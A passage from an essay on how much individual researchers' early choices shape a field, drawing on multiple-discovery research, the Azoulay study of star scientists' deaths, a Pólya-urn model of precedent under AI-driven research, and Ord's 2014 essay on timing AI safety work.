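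All of Sohl-Dickstein's examples are choices that turned out to matter, so we can't use them to estimate how often small choices do. We would also need to count hobbyists whose operating systems nobody used and professional bodies that soon folded. Liebowitz and Margolis similarly complain that the history of the keyboard mostly leaves out events that did not help QWERTY win.

By a rough count, people brought rabbits to Australia more than 90 times, and one of those importations led to the invasion, a chance of about 1% for each. But a small chance of a very large effect can still be worth worrying about. Rabbits cost Australian agriculture about $200 million a year, so if every importation had been equally risky, each would have had an expected cost of about $2 million a year. Someone planning to ship rabbits should have thought hard about it, even though the shipment would probably have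 done little harm.

The same reasoning could support Sohl-Dickstein's advice to researchers, but only for those who can tell whether their choice is more likely to help or harm. If a research project has a 1% chance of transforming AI, and the change is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, its expected value is roughly zero.

PageRank is a different kind of example because other people had similar ideas at about the same time. Larry Page and Sergey Brin started work on it at Stanford in 1996. It ranks a web page by the links pointing to it, giving more weight to links from pages that rank highly. Robin Li, who later co-founded the Chinese search company Baidu, also developed a search engine in 1996 that ranked pages by their links, and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised a related method soon afterwards. Without Page and Brin, search engines would probably still have started using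 links within a few years. Sohl-Dickstein's example includes their decision to commercialise the algorithm, which may have mattered more. Another company with an equally good search engine might have made different decisions about advertising or which other products to build.

### Who would have done the work anyway

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two people or teams and a couple involved as many as nine. Merton also thought that many discoveries look unique only because rivals abandon their work once someone else publishes.

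His evidence has the same weakness as Sohl-Dickstein's. He collected discoveries that several people had made, so his collection doesn't show what share of all discoveries are duplicated. But it does show that duplication is common enough for a researcher to take seriously. AI companies now duplicate each other's work too, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their proofs of Valiant's conjecture.

How replaceable a researcher is depends heavily on how many others are trying. If n other teams each have an independent chance q of finding the same result in the next few years, the chance that none of them does is

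(1 − q)^n.

If each other team has an independent 10% chance of doing the same work, the chance that none of them does it is 59% with five other teams and about 0.5% with 50. Sohl-Dickstein therefore advises researchers to look for ideas that nobody else recognises as important. PageRank was a poor choice of research project by that standard, although it was a very good basis for a business.

The deaths of leading scientists give more direct evidence about how much individuals matter. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields these scientists had worked in with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived.

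After a star researcher's death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the extra papers had fully offset the collaborators' decline. Total output rose by about 5%, but the margin of error includes no change. These counts leave out the star's own papers, so they don't show that anyone replaced what the star would have written.

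The new papers built on different earlier work, and an unusually large share became highly cited. Most came from scientists in other fields rather than the star's rivals. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control of funding or journals to block outsiders. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In some close-knit subfields, though, the star's collaborators may have kept newcomers out even after the star's death.

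The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. But older scientists are not notably worse than younger ones at accepting revolutionary ideas, according to Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019). Pierre Azoulay says his conclusion is "not that stars are bad" but that they may stay at the top for too long (Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*).

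The study suggests that an eminent scientist has more influence over which ideas a subfield pursues than over how much research it produces. It also suggests that this influence can fade within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early choices lock a field in permanently. But most of these scientists died late in their careers, and a founder's influence may be largest at the start. We can't tell from their deaths what their subfields would have looked like if they had never worked in them. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. The study's full sample of eminent scientists covered only about 5% of the profession, so a typical researcher's influence is presumably much smaller.

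### Whether AI builds on people's work or redoes it

A short window could make one person matter more, because fewer other people have time to join the field. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and doubles every two years. One researcher is 1% of the field today. That share will be 0.5% if AI takes over the field's research in two years, but only about 0.03% if it takes over in ten, when the field will have 3,200 people.

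This advantage is greatest in small fields where people have not yet agreed on the basic questions. Sohl-Dickstein says safety research has a "huge importance to field size ratio" and often still lacks foundations, including the right questions to ask. He also thinks technical people in policy jobs are among the scarcest resources. A simple model supports his use of that ratio. If a field's total value is V × ln(n), where n is the number of researchers and V measures the field's importance, then one more researcher adds about V/n. A newcomer would therefore add 100 times as much to a field of 100 people as to an equally important field of 10,000. But a field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and then a newcomer may add very little.

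The same short window could make one researcher matter less, because AI may soon do most of the research, with labour equivalent to millions of researchers by Cotra's estimate. How much early human choices still matter then depends on how far they guide AI's work.

The urn can be adapted to show this. Suppose a field has two competing approaches. Each new piece of work has a chance f of following the existing balance between them, as in Pólya's urn, and otherwise the researcher or AI picks an approach without regard to what came before. If the total amount of work grows by a factor of G, the fraction of an early push that survives is about

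G^−(1 − f).

| Chance that new work follows the existing balance (f) | Early influence left after 100-fold growth | After 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 3% |
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |

An early choice can therefore keep half its influence through a thousandfold expansion, but only if AI follows precedent 90% of the time. If AI reconsiders half the questions from scratch, the choice loses almost all its influence.

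AI may follow precedent because it learns from what people have written, it uses their software, and companies train it on tests that people designed. If researchers settle on a poor test for dangerous behaviour, developers may train many generations of AI to pass it.

But AI also makes it easier to start again. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that a company will sensibly keep an inferior technology as long as running it costs less than replacing it. AI lowers the cost of replacement wherever the work is mostly thinking or programming. It is already good at rewriting programs, so a poor choice of software made in 2026 may be easy to reverse in 2030. A law, a professional body or the spread of rabbits across a continent would be much harder to undo, because making research easier doesn't remove the people, interests or animals that keep these things in place.

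Some of the choices Sohl-Dickstein lists are therefore more likely to last than others. A model's architecture may be obsolete within a few years, whether or not people can interpret it, but a definition of "dangerous" that governments write into law could outlast many models. Few researchers get to write such a definition, though, and those who do usually share the decision with many other people.

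### Which early work keeps its value

Ord's July 2014 essay discusses when to work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future. He points out that someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that they chose the wrong risk or approach, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easier. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

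By contrast, he thought early work on course setting (finding a better direction for a field) or growth (such as recruiting people who go on to recruit others) could be worth ten times as much. Education and improving how an organisation runs are worth more early on because their benefits last. He also favoured building money and political influence early, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter most.

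These estimates assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord based this on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher by 2050. A shorter wait changes his conclusions, sometimes completely.

Movement-building loses the most value if time is short. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of later work. At 20% growth a year, one hour becomes about 95 hours after 25 years, close to his figure, but only 1.7 hours after three years. If recruits need a year or two of training before they can contribute, even that gain could disappear.

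Research on specific dangers, on the other hand, becomes more valuable as the time left shrinks. People can now study AI agents that break into other companies' computers, while Ord's readers in 2014 could only imagine such agents. A researcher with three years left is therefore much less likely than one in 2014 to be working on a danger that never appears.

The value of course setting is harder to estimate. If a better plan makes 100 researchers 10% more effective, it adds 250 person-years of work over 25 years but only 30 over three. The gain could be far larger than either figure if AI systems continue in the direction people have chosen. If the systems reconsider the direction themselves, the gain would be about 30 person-years, still far more than the few months one person might spend on the plan.

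Ord's last reason for starting early is that some work has to happen in order. Adding more builders doesn't let the tenth floor of a skyscraper go up before the ninth. If a safety method needs five stages of at least six months each, it will take at least two and a half years, so a field with three years left has to start within six months. Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others, and his examples from business lasted a couple of years at most. A delay of that length would hardly have affected plans for 2040, but it is most of the time available to someone who expects AI to overtake human researchers in 2029.

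Nobody knows which date to plan for, so Ord thinks people who want the arrival of AI to go well should treat their combined work as a portfolio. One group can study the agents companies are releasing this year while another trains students who will be useful only if AI takes decades. One researcher's choice then matters most when it fills a gap the others have left.
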